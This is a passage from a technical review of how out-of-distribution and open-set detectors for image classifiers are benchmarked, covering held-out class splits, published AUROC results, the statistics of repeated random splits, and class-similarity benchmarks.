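Some of the telltale differences between datasets come from resizing the photographs. TinyImageNet images are 64 pixels wide and CIFAR-10 images are 32, so researchers have to shrink the TinyImageNet images to match. In *The Effect of Covariate Shift and Network Training on Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mariani, Klomp and colleagues (2023) shrank the same TinyImageNet and LSUN photographs with several standard methods. The AUROC changed a lot with the method, especially for a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, and less for one based on the maximum softmax probability. Because the photographs were the same each time, only the shrinking can explain the change. One method, which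 keeps the nearest pixel and discards its neighbours, leaves visible noise. Mariani and colleagues saw very similar noise in a widely used set of ready-made images released with the detector ODIN, and knew of no earlier paper that mentioned it.

### Leaving out one class at a time

Ahmed and Courville recommend training one network for each class in the dataset, with that class held out. For CIFAR-10, each network learns nine classes and is then tested on 9,000 images from those classes and 1,000 from the held-out class. They scored the results by average precision because AUROC can be misleadingly high when anomalies are rare. In the CIFAR-10 test, a 5% false-alarm rate means 450 false alarms, against at most 1,000 correct ones.

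They ran the test on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a similar ten-class dataset with fewer labelled images. They also built five small sets of closely related ImageNet classes for uses such as species identification, where the new class resembles the known ones. The table shows averages over all the held-out classes of each set. The last column is for networks also trained to predict how far a picture had been rotated.

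| Set | Classes | Random scores | Maximum softmax probability | With rotation task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 34.9% | 40.2% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 21.1% | 24.4% |
| Hound dogs | 12 | 8.3% | 23.9% | 24.7% |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0% | 21.5% | 21.7% |
| Snakes | 9 | 11.1% | 18.6% | 20.2% |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7% | 21.2% | 22.9% |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.2% |

The CIFAR-10 networks labelled 96% of known images correctly, yet their scores for held-out classes were far below the near-perfect scores that a pixel model gets on unrelated datasets. Scores also varied widely between classes. Deer reached 49.1% but automobiles only 14.1%, probably because trucks were still among the known classes and a network can confidently misclassify a car as a truck. The worst result was 13.0%, for the spider *Argiope aurantia*. Random scores would get 16.7%, so the networks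 tended to be more confident about this unknown spider than about the known ones.

The rotation task was meant to make networks learn the overall shape of objects. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average by more than five points and the result for cats by 15 points. On the ImageNet sets, the gains were small, and several were within the variation between training runs.

Ahmed and Courville also warn that better accuracy need not mean better detection. When they blanked out a random square near the centre of each training image, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 96.03% to 96.27%, while average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. That fall is smaller than the 0.7-point standard deviation between runs, so the experiment shows only that detection did not improve with accuracy.

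Classes from one dataset can still differ in more than the object shown. Ahmed and Courville noticed that photographers usually hold ringneck snakes in their hands, because the snakes are small, and that race cars mostly appear on race tracks. A detector could therefore respond to the hand or the track instead of the object. They advise against relying on a single class split, which might favour methods that exploit such cues.

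### Five classes against five

In research on uncertainty, a similar test serves to measure epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from a lack of training data. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2019), in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, wanted to estimate it with a single network instead of an ensemble. Their method, orthonormal certificates, works on the features $\phi(x)$ in the network's last layer. After ordinary training, they train a set of k linear functions, the columns of a matrix C, to output zero for every training image:

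$$\hat{C} = \arg\min_C \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(C^{\top}\phi(x_i),\, 0\big) + \lambda\,\lVert C^{\top}C - I\rVert$$

Here ℓ is a loss that penalises any nonzero output. The uncertainty score is $\lVert C^{\top}\phi(x)\rVert^2$, so setting C to zero would minimise the first term but give every input a score of zero. The second term prevents this by pushing the functions to have length one and point in different directions.

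With a squared-error loss, the certificates learn the directions in which the training features vary least. An image from a new class gets a high score if its features differ from the training features along one of these directions. The certificates will therefore fail to detect a new class that differs from the known ones only in directions where the known classes already vary a lot.

For the test, Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz used CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. They randomly split each dataset's ten classes into five known and five held-out classes. After training two kinds of network on the known classes, they measured how well each score separated test images of the known classes from those of the held-out classes. They remark that this is much harder than the usual test, in which the two groups of images often come from different datasets.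 The table gives the AUROC of every score they compared.

| Uncertainty score | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Random network distillation | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
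| Bayesian linear regression | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Geometrical margin | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| ODIN | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Gap between the top two probabilities | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| BALD | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Certificates, no orthonormality term | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
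| Orthonormal certificates | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Oracle | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The oracle is a classifier trained on examples of both known and held-out classes, so it has information that no real detector would have. It scores 0.94 on CIFAR-10, which means that the difference between the two groups is largely present in what the network computes. The certificates recover part of this difference and score 0.83. Plain softmax entropy scores almost as high, at 0.80. Several methods designed to detect novelty do much worse than entropy. Deep SVDD, which trains a function to map all known examples to one point, hardly beats random scores.

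Entropy beats the certificates on SVHN. BALD beats them on Fashion-MNIST, ties with them on MNIST and has almost the same average over the four datasets, 0.90. BALD measures the disagreement between repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off, so it needs a specially trained network and many passes per image. The certificates' advantage over BALD is mainly that they need less computation.

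Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz report a spread of ±0.01 for both the certificates and entropy on CIFAR-10. The spread measures how much the AUROC changed with each method's settings, such as λ. This is useful because a developer without unknown examples cannot tune these settings. But it does not measure how the AUROC would change with another class split, and there are 252 ways to choose five known classes out of ten. A lead of 0.03 could shrink or vanish with a different split.

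### Whether detectors respond to the dataset or to the object

The pixel model shows that a detector can pass unrelated-dataset tests without recognising objects. Mariani and colleagues tested whether neural detectors do this too. TinyImageNet and the scene collection Places contain some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs, which a CIFAR-10 network should accept. The researchers separated these pictures from the rest using labels that Yang and colleagues had made for another benchmark, and measured the AUROC for distinguishing each group from CIFAR-10. The two AUROCs rose and fell together across detectors and training methods, a correlation that Mariani and colleagues call "fairly strong". They concluded that the detectors rely mostly on covariate shift.

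This conclusion goes further than the evidence. If a detector responded only to new objects, its AUROC for TinyImageNet's dogs should stay near 0.5, however well it flagged the other pictures. The correlation is evidence against such a detector. But a training method that gives a network sharper features could help it detect both an unfamiliar camera and an unfamiliar object, and the two AUROCs would then rise together even if detection depended heavily on the objects. Mariani and colleagues concede that a difference in class always comes with some difference in the images, so the two influences are hard to separate.

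Their other results include a clearer sign that the choice of test matters. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and compared two of the common scores on several kinds of unknown image:

| Unknown images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textures | 0.787 | 0.931 |
| House numbers | 0.723 | 0.840 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.783 | 0.753 |

The Mahalanobis distance wins easily on textures and house numbers but loses on CIFAR-10, the only one of the three datasets drawn from the same image collection as the training data. Mariani and colleagues averaged the distance over many layers of the network, including early layers that respond to simple patterns, and this may be why the score was so sensitive to image style. A researcher who tested only on textures would pick the wrong score for detecting new objects in pictures similar to the training data.

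The problem gets worse when a detector trains on unknown images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, studied detectors that use OOD data to adjust a constant or to learn which features signal novelty. Researchers commonly test such a detector on new images from the same OOD dataset. This rules out memorisation of individual images, but the detector may still have learned to recognise the dataset. Lee and Kang therefore tested each detector twice on the same half of an OOD dataset, once after training on the other half and once after training on several other OOD datasets instead. They used 11 networks trained on ImageNet, with five OOD datasets, and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100, with six OOD datasets.

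The table compares a linear classifier on the network's features with a score that uses no OOD data. The miss rates are FPR95 values.

| Network and detector | AUROC, trained on same dataset | AUROC, trained on others | Miss rate, same | Miss rate, others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, no OOD data | 89.1% | 89.1% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| ImageNet, linear classifier | 98.9% | 91.7% | 5.0% | 35.3% |
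| CIFAR-100, no OOD data | 80.8% | 80.8% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| CIFAR-100, linear classifier | 94.5% | 74.7% | 26.2% | 79.8% |

On ImageNet, most of the apparent gain from training on OOD data disappears when the detector is tested on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, the trained detector does worse than the score that used no OOD data. Adjusting a single constant on the benchmark's designated validation dataset did no such harm, and the two measurements then agreed to within 0.02 points on average.

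Lee and Kang traced the loss to information about which known classes an image is close to. They gave a linear classifier the distances from an image to every known class, once in a fixed order and once sorted by size. Sorting keeps the distances but hides which class each one belongs to. On ImageNet, moving to a new dataset lowered AUROC by 8.3 points with the fixed order and 3.1 with the sorted distances. On CIFAR-100, the drops were 16.8 and 6.8 points. With the fixed order, a detector can learn that images near certain known classes tend to be OOD, which may not be true of another OOD dataset.

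For linear detectors, the size of the loss follows from geometry. Let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the average features of the known images to those of OOD dataset t, and let $\theta_t$ be the angle between this vector and the average one for the other OOD datasets. Lengths and angles take the spread of the features into account. Then

$$d'_{\text{same}} - d'_{\text{others}} = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert \,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

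where $d'$ is the distance between the average scores of known and unknown images, in standard deviations. If all OOD datasets differed from the known data in the same direction, the cosine would be one and a detector trained on some of them would work just as well on the rest. The average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that hide the identity of the nearby classes and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses.

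These results support only part of the case for held-out classes. Lee and Kang held out whole datasets, and a detector can recognise a dataset by its cameras as well as by its objects. Their findings also don't apply to scores such as softmax entropy, which involve no training on OOD data. But one of their five test datasets comes close to held-out classes, because it consists of 49,000 pictures from ImageNet categories outside the standard 1,000. The linear classifier's AUROC on this dataset fell by 15.1 points when it was trained only on other OOD datasets, the largest drop of the five. Training on unrelated datasets was thus a poor substitute for training on new ImageNet classes, although part of the difference between datasets may arise because AUROC on the easier ones was near its maximum in both measurements.

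### Whether success carries over to other kinds of novelty

A detector that can flag held-out classes won't necessarily flag stranger inputs. The ideal score that Paplhám and colleagues describe depends on the density of the OOD data, which differs between new classes, corrupted images and pictures from another domain. The ideal detector for new animals may therefore rank noise poorly.

Kirchheim and colleagues tested this with the maximum softmax probability. They trained networks on part of CIFAR-100's classes, with 1,000 random seeds, and measured the AUROC for detecting the held-out classes, house numbers and two kinds of random noise. House numbers were easier to detect than held-out classes, which is consistent with the case against unrelated datasets. Noise tended to be harder to detect than held-out classes, even though people can easily tell it from a photograph. They conclude that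 held-out classes do not provide a lower bound on performance.

The failure on noise may matter less in practice than it seems, because a developer can check simple pixel statistics alongside the network's own uncertainty score, and that check would catch the noise. A strange input that neither the score nor such a check detects would be more serious, and no test with held-out classes can rule out that possibility.

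A test could still be useful if it ranked detectors in the right order. Wang and colleagues' comparison of open-set and OOD benchmarks was encouraging on this point, but Lee and Kang's figures are mixed. They compared 11 detectors that do not train on OOD images. On ImageNet, the near-OOD data were the categories outside the standard 1,000 and a second set of similar photographs, and the far-OOD data included textures and wildlife pictures. The detectors' average scores on the two groups have a rank correlation of 0.75, so a detector that did well on one usually did well on the other. On CIFAR-100, the correlation is −0.66. Most of the near-OOD scores are within about one point of each other, so their exact order means little. But the three detectors with the lowest near-OOD scores, all of which use the network's features, had the highest far-OOD scores. One of them, a refined Mahalanobis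 distance, scored 2.7 points below the maximum softmax probability on near-OOD data and 6.3 points above it on far-OOD data. Mariani and colleagues' figures show the same reversal.

Held-out classes have also worked poorly for tuning detectors meant for other OOD data. Lee and Kang tried a published technique that retrains the classifier on subsets of its classes and uses the remaining classes to choose a constant in the detector. On CIFAR-100, the chosen value varied about tenfold between class splits, and the resulting detector did worse than a score with no constant to tune.

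Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz report one more favourable case. Their certificates had the best average on held-out classes among the methods that work with an already trained network, and they were also the best at rejecting a different dataset. With a network trained on MNIST, they rejected 96% of Fashion-MNIST images, while the next best method, ODIN, rejected 85%. This is an easy form of transfer, though, because digits and clothing are very different.

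Outside image classification, novelty within a single dataset can be almost undetectable. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) trained networks to predict physical properties of crystals, such as the refractive index. They held out groups of materials from training, for example all carbides or all cubic crystals, and tested 15 detectors on the networks' features. Over 264 combinations of property, network design and held-out group, the best detector had an average AUROC of 0.531, and every detector's median AUROC was within 0.01 of chance (0.5).

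Yu and colleagues tested whether the detectors were at fault by training classifiers on labelled examples of known and held-out materials, much like the oracle of Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz. The classifiers averaged only 0.543, scoring about 0.60 for refractive index and shear stiffness and no better than chance for the other three properties. For those three, the networks had apparently discarded the information that distinguishes the held-out materials. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can use coarse features such as density and average bond stiffness to predict how strongly a material resists compression, without retaining information about which elements the material contains.

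These networks predict numbers, so they have no softmax scores, and their training does not reward forming a separate cluster for each class. The study also left out ensembles. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well an image classifier would detect a held-out class. But they suggest that the CIFAR-10 oracle's 0.94 depends on the training task, because a network trained to tell cats from deer learns features that also help to distinguish frogs.

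The crystal networks' predictions were at least as accurate for the held-out materials as for the known ones in 111 of the 264 combinations. In the other 153, the detectors based on distance or density performed better when accuracy fell more. For the best detector, differences in this drop in accuracy accounted for 45% of the variation in AUROC.

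## The case for random class selection, and how many repeats it needs

A researcher who holds out classes has to choose which ones. There are 210 ways to choose six known classes from ten, and about $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ ways to choose 20 from TinyImageNet's 200. Kirchheim and colleagues calculate that there are about $5 \times 10^{290}$ ways to choose 600 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some splits are easier than others, for example when the held-out classes look nothing like the known ones, so researchers usually draw a few splits at random and average the results.

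### Why leave the choice to chance

Random selection keeps researchers from picking classes that suit their method. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, so one of the 210 possible splits with four held-out classes trains the network only on animals and holds out only vehicles. A researcher who wanted a flattering result could report that split.

Even milder selection, such as reporting the best of five random splits, can inflate results. If AUROC varies between splits with a standard deviation of 4 points and is roughly normally distributed, the best of five will on average be almost five points above the mean of all splits. For comparison, Huang, Wang and colleagues beat the best earlier method by 1.2 points or less on three of their five standard tests.

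A fixed rule also prevents such selection, but it yields only one split, which may be unusual. For a 30-class subset of ImageNet, Huang, Wang and colleagues used the first ten classes alphabetically as the known classes. In their test on the full dataset, the 100 known classes are all animals, and a network trained on a mix of animals and objects might do better or worse.

Random selection also gives the average a clear meaning. Kirchheim and colleagues treat a method's score as a function $\mathcal{O}_M(x)$ of the random seed x, the number that determines every random choice in an experiment. These choices include the class split, the network's starting weights and the order of the training images. The quantity of interest is the expected score over all seeds. Nobody can compute it exactly, but a Monte Carlo estimate, the average over N random seeds, comes close if N is large:

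$$\mathbb{E}_x[\mathcal{O}_M(x)] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{O}_M(x_i)$$

The standard protocol uses the same estimate with N = 5. *Open-Set Recognition with Gradient-Based Representations* (Lee and AlRegib, 2021) averages over five random splits of CIFAR-10, and *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) still averages over five runs. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) uses four splits to match earlier papers. Kirchheim and colleagues call the choice of three to five splits arbitrary because they knew of no theory or experiment supporting it.

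### A thousand simulations instead of five

Kirchheim and colleagues first checked how much of the variation comes from the split. They trained networks with 100 different seeds on each of the five MNIST splits that Miller and colleagues had used. The seed determined the starting weights, the order of the training data and the division of the images into training and test sets. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability differed between the splits, as expected, but it also varied considerably between seeds on the same split.

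Next they tested whether five simulations are enough to find the best method. They compared five methods on colour images:

- the maximum softmax probability;
- temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax;
- ODIN, which also changes each image slightly in the direction that raises the predicted class's probability;
- OpenMax;
- Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions made with random parts of the network switched off.

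They ran 1,000 simulations for each method and dataset, where a typical paper runs five. This took about 113 hours on two A100 GPUs. To imitate a published comparison, they drew five of these simulations per method, averaged the scores and recorded which method had the best average. They repeated this 10,000 times.

Five simulations were not enough to pick the same winner consistently. ODIN usually won most often, but on every dataset and with every measure, temperature scaling and OpenMax also had a substantial chance of winning. The results were most evenly split on TinyImageNet scored by AUPR-OUT, where each of the five methods won more than 15% of the comparisons, close to the 20% expected if the winner were picked at random.

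Kirchheim and colleagues also asked how many simulations it takes to establish a difference between two methods. They used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two sets of scores have equal variance, at a significance level of 0.05. They compared five methods, which gives ten pairs on each dataset. Across all datasets, five or fewer simulations were enough for only six pairings, and for several others even 1,000 were not enough. The count of six may be too high, because testing repeatedly as results accumulate and stopping at the first significant one produces false positives more than 5% of the time.

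Two methods that still can't be told apart after 1,000 simulations probably differ by less than a point, so a user could choose either. If single results have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, the difference between two averages of 1,000 results has a standard error of only 0.2 points.

One limitation of the study is that Welch's test treats the two sets of scores as independent. The imitation contests apparently did so too, with each method drawing its own five simulations. This is realistic when a paper copies competing methods' scores from earlier papers that used other splits. But all five methods can work with the same trained network, so a researcher could compare them on identical splits and would then need far fewer simulations. Kirchheim and colleagues also caution that other settings might have produced other winners, since they wanted to test the protocol, not rank the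 methods.

### More splits or more training runs

Results vary for two main reasons: different splits have different difficulty, and networks trained on the same split with different seeds perform differently. Write $\sigma_{\text{split}}$ for the standard deviation between splits and $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ for the standard deviation between seeds on one split. If a researcher draws S splits and trains R networks on each, the variance of the overall average is

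$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{split}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S \times R}$$

Adding splits reduces both terms, while adding seeds per split reduces only the second. The standard error, which is the square root of this variance, measures how far the average typically lies from the expected score. The table lists the standard error for standard deviations of 4 points between splits and 2 points between seeds.

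| Design | Networks trained | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 split, 50 seeds | 50 | 4.0 points |
| 5 splits, 1 seed each | 5 | 2.0 points |
| 5 splits, 10 seeds each | 50 | 1.8 points |
| 50 splits, 1 seed each | 50 | 0.6 points |

Training ten networks instead of one on each of five splits takes ten times as much compute and barely improves the estimate of the expected score. Using the same compute to train one network on each of 50 splits cuts the error by more than two thirds. A researcher who wants a good estimate should therefore use a new split for each seed.

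Extra seeds still help show where the variation comes from. The spread among networks trained on the same split estimates $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$. The variance of the split averages estimates $\sigma_{\text{split}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{seed}}^2/R$, so subtracting the seed term gives an estimate of $\sigma_{\text{split}}^2$. With only one seed per split, one cannot separate the two sources.

*UniSpector* (2026), a system for recognising unfamiliar defects in industrial products, takes a few example images of each defect as a prompt. Its evaluation separates variation due to the class split from variation due to the choice of example images by combining three random splits with three random choices of images, for a total of nine runs. The average still depends on only three class splits. If the choice of images contributed a standard deviation of 2 points and the split 4 points, these nine runs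 would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, against 1.5 for nine runs with nine different splits.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern in ordinary benchmarks without held-out classes. They studied five tasks and changed one source of randomness at a time, with 200 seeds for each. Drawing different training and test examples caused the most variance, generally more than twice as much as using different starting weights. They recommend varying as many sources as possible at once, rather than only the starting weights, as many researchers do.

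### Comparing methods on the same splits

A hard split tends to lower every method's score, so testing two methods on the same splits removes much of this shared variation from the difference between them. The table shows invented AUROC values for two uncertainty scores computed from the same five networks, each trained on a different split.

| Split | Score A | Score B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
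| 1 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 78.5 | 77.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 80.2 | 78.5 | 1.7 |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 | 4.3 | 0.4 |

A wins on every split by a similar margin, so the mean paired difference of 1.7 points has a standard error of only $0.45/\sqrt{5} = 0.2$ points and a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 2.3 points. Treating the two columns as independent ignores the fact that each row comes from one network. The standard error is then 2.8 points, and the same difference could easily be chance.

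Pairing removes less variation when the methods train their own networks. Each difference then contains the seed noise of two networks, and one method may suit some splits better than others. Suppose again that the standard deviations are 4 and 2 points, and that one method is better by the same amount on every split. The variance of a single difference is $2 \times (4^2 + 2^2) = 40$ if the methods use separate splits and $2 \times 2^2 = 8$ if they share them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, one needs about $7.84 \times \text{variance}/\delta^2$ repeats:

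| True difference | Repeats per method, separate splits | Repeats per method, shared splits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 points | 1,250 | 250 |
| 1 point | 310 | 63 |
| 2 points | 78 | 16 |

Five repeats would reliably detect only differences of about eight points or more with separate splits, or about four or more with shared splits. These thresholds depend on the assumed standard deviations, but they help explain why Kirchheim and colleagues could settle so few pairings with five simulations.

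Many published comparisons cannot be paired because they mix new results with old ones. Huang, Wang and colleagues took all the rival scores in their main comparison from other papers, and Lee and AlRegib did the same. On CIFAR-10, the better of Huang, Wang and colleagues' two methods scores 0.5 points higher than the best earlier method. Miller and colleagues list "±" values between 3.0 and 4.4 points for most methods on the same dataset. If the spread behind the 0.5-point lead was close to that size, five splits are too few to show that the new method is better.

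Copied scores can also differ for reasons other than chance. The detector C2AE reconstructs each image and treats a poor reconstruction as evidence of an unknown class. Miller and colleagues report its AUROC on CIFAR-10 as 71.1%, while Huang, Wang and colleagues report 89.5%, as do Lee and AlRegib. The standard deviation across splits is about 4 points, so two averages over five splits should rarely differ by more than about 5 points. The two figures must therefore come from different experimental set-ups, and whether a new method beats C2AE depends on which figure a paper copies.

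Sharing the splits would help. *Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition* (2022) lists the classes in each of its splits and asks later papers to use the same ones. For a paired analysis, papers would also have to publish the score on every split, not just the average. If everyone uses the same five splits for years, however, researchers may keep the methods that happen to do well on them, and the average will no longer estimate performance on a random split. Using a larger shared list, or rerunning all the methods on fresh splits, would reduce this problem.

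A paired test can match results by patient instead of by split. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues, 2026) compared how often two scores flagged recordings from each patient. It used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the larger ones tend to favour one score. The difference was not significant for any of the four held-out seizure types.

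A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter, since with enough repeats a test will detect a lead of 0.1 points. Bouthillier and colleagues propose estimating the probability that one method beats the other in a single run, and requiring that probability to be high enough. In the invented example, A beats B on all five splits. If A won only 52% of the time, its advantage would hardly matter to someone training one network, even if thousands of runs had established it.

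### What the number after "±" means

Suppose a paper reports an AUROC of 80 ± 4 over five splits. If 4 is the standard deviation, it describes how much single results vary, which is useful for judging what might happen on one new split. The standard error of the average is then $4/\sqrt{5} = 1.8$ points, and the 95% confidence interval is 80 ± 5.0. Papers may report any of these three numbers after the ± sign. The standard error or confidence interval is better for judging an average, and comparing methods requires the confidence interval for their paired difference.

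A confidence interval based on few repeats is wide because the same repeats must also be used to estimate the standard deviation. A 95% interval extends 2.0 standard errors to each side of the mean with 50 repeats, 2.8 with five and 4.3 with three. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), which is not about unknown classes, shows the effect. It compares versions of an image classifier on one fixed split, with three training seeds each. Two versions differ by 0.03 points on average, but the paired interval extends from −1.8 to 1.7 points, so the paper rightly does not conclude that they perform equally well.

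A paper must also state what changed between repeats. The results table in Miller and colleagues' paper doesn't define its "±" values, and 13 of its 43 entries have none because the original papers did not report them. Huang, Wang and colleagues do state, when comparing their own scores, that the standard deviations come from five different class splits. *X-Palm* (2026), a dataset for identifying people by their palms, lists everything that its error bars cover: the choice of images, their assignment to reference and test sets, and the randomness of training. Its results varied considerably more when some people were unknown to the system than when all were known. The paper attributes this to the selection of people, which changes between runs only when some are unknown.

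Even a clearly defined "±" can leave out the most important variation. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues trained a network to recognise types of epileptic seizure from recordings of brain activity. They held out each of four types in turn and repeated this with three seeds, each with a new division of patients. For the energy score, a smooth version of the maximum logit, they report an average AUROC of 0.583 ± 0.024 on the held-out types. They define "±" as the standard deviation over seeds after averaging over the four types, so it leaves out the variation between types, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.64. Some of that range is probably noise, because the type with the highest AUROC had the fewest recordings.

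All seven scores they tested averaged between 0.54 and 0.58 on the held-out seizure types, with differences smaller than one standard deviation. On four rarer seizure types that they never used for training, the Mahalanobis distance had the highest average, 0.66, but the gaps between the leading scores were about as large as the variation between seeds. They therefore did not claim a reliable ranking.

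The average can mislead. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) held out each class of three datasets in turn, using simple detectors that measure how far an image lies from the training images and never see class labels. On CIFAR-10 pixels, the AUROC had a standard deviation of about 13 points across the ten held-out classes, and it was below 0.5 in 43% of cases. In those cases, the detectors scored the unknown images as more normal than the known ones. An average near 0.5 would suggest random scores, even though the detectors were well above chance on some classes and well below it on others. Publishing the result for each split, or at least the range, makes such cases visible.

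### Which classes the average describes

With ten classes, a researcher can run all 210 splits, which removes any uncertainty from the choice of split. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, the standard error of the average over splits is only 0.14 points. But every split reuses the same ten classes, so the average is weak evidence of how the method would do with other classes.

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, discuss the same problem for repeated divisions of a dataset's examples into training and test sets. The average over K random divisions has the variance

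$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single result across new datasets, and τ is the covariance between two results from the same dataset. As K grows, the first term vanishes but the second approaches τ, which only new data can reduce. Eve and colleagues nevertheless found that adding divisions kept helping for longer than expected. On real data, 20 divisions reduced the noise from the limited test set as much as a test set up to 11 times larger would have.

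The formula also applies to class splits. Suppose each class has its own unknown difficulty, with a standard deviation of 10 points between classes. If we ignore seed noise and the influence of the known classes, one split with four held-out classes has a variance of $10^2/4 = 25$. The average over all 210 splits equals the average over the ten classes, so its variance, τ, is $10^2/10 = 10$. As an estimate for classes in general, one split has a standard error of 5.0 points, five splits 3.6 and fifty splits 3.2, and further splits hardly reduce it. Within the one dataset, the standard deviation between splits is $\sqrt{25 - 10} = 3.9$ points, close to the 4 points assumed earlier. Fifty splits can thus determine the average for CIFAR-10's classes to within about half a point and still leave an error of about three points for classes in general.

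Even the three points depend on the ten classes being a random sample of those the network will meet. Nobody chose CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles that way, and splitting them repeatedly can't show how a detector responds to a mushroom or a tumour. Testing on more classes or more datasets helps. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, compared detectors of unusual graphs, such as molecules, on nine datasets. They computed confidence intervals by resampling the nine datasets with replacement 4,000 times, using the same resamples for every detector so that the comparisons stayed paired. They examined variation between training seeds separately. The same two detectors led under every rule they tried for choosing which stage of training to test, while the order of the others depended on the rule, the settings and the seed. Their intervals refer to datasets like those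 nine, a broader population than the splits of a single dataset.

The choice of network similarly limits the result. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) divides the variation in AUROC into parts due to the network's training, the detection method and the kind of OOD data. When the hardest kind of OOD data was excluded, the particular combination of network and method accounted for a third of the variation. The best detector for one training recipe may therefore not be the best for another, and repeating the first recipe with new seeds and splits would not reveal this.

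## The case for choosing held-out classes by similarity

An average over random class splits mixes held-out classes that are hard to detect, such as trucks when automobiles are a known class, with easy ones, such as ships when most known classes are animals. An average AUROC of 80% can come from scores near 80% on every held-out class, or from 95% on half of them and 65% on the rest. The developer of a bird-identification app would want to know which, because many of the unknown birds that users photograph will look much like known ones.

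Some researchers therefore control the difficulty by grouping the unseen classes according to how much they resemble the known ones and reporting a separate score for each group. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tested 21 detectors on 56 networks and found that the kind of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than any other factor. But that data ranged from unseen ImageNet classes to handwritten digits, a wider range than the held-out classes of one dataset would cover.

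### What makes a class new

Vaze and colleagues objected that the standard suite of class splits uses small datasets and has no definition of a class. They imagine a classifier trained on a Labrador and a British Shorthair cat that then receives a poodle. The training labels could stand for breeds or for dogs and cats, so they don't determine whether the poodle is a new class or a dog that the network should accept.

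The same problem affects CIFAR+10, whose four vehicle classes differ from the unknown ones in so many ways that we cannot tell from a high score which difference the network used. A network trained on 100 bird species is much less likely to learn the wrong distinction, because its classes consistently differ only in species. Vaze and colleagues therefore built their Semantic Shift Benchmark from three datasets, one each for types of bird, car and aircraft, and added ImageNet for scale.

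### How the Semantic Shift Benchmark ranks unseen classes

The bird dataset has 200 species, and each image has labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. For each species i, Vaze and colleagues recorded how often each attribute occurs in its images and scaled this list of 312 frequencies to length one, giving a vector $m_i$. The similarity of a held-out species u to the known ones is its similarity to the closest of them:

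$$s(u) = \max_{c \,\in\, \text{known}} \; m_u \cdot m_c$$

With only three attributes, a known species might have the frequencies (0.9, 0.1, 0) and a held-out species (0.8, 0.3, 0). After scaling, their dot product is 0.97, so the held-out species counts as hard. A second known species with frequencies (0, 0.1, 0.9) would score 0.04 against the held-out species, but this wouldn't change the result because the formula uses the maximum.

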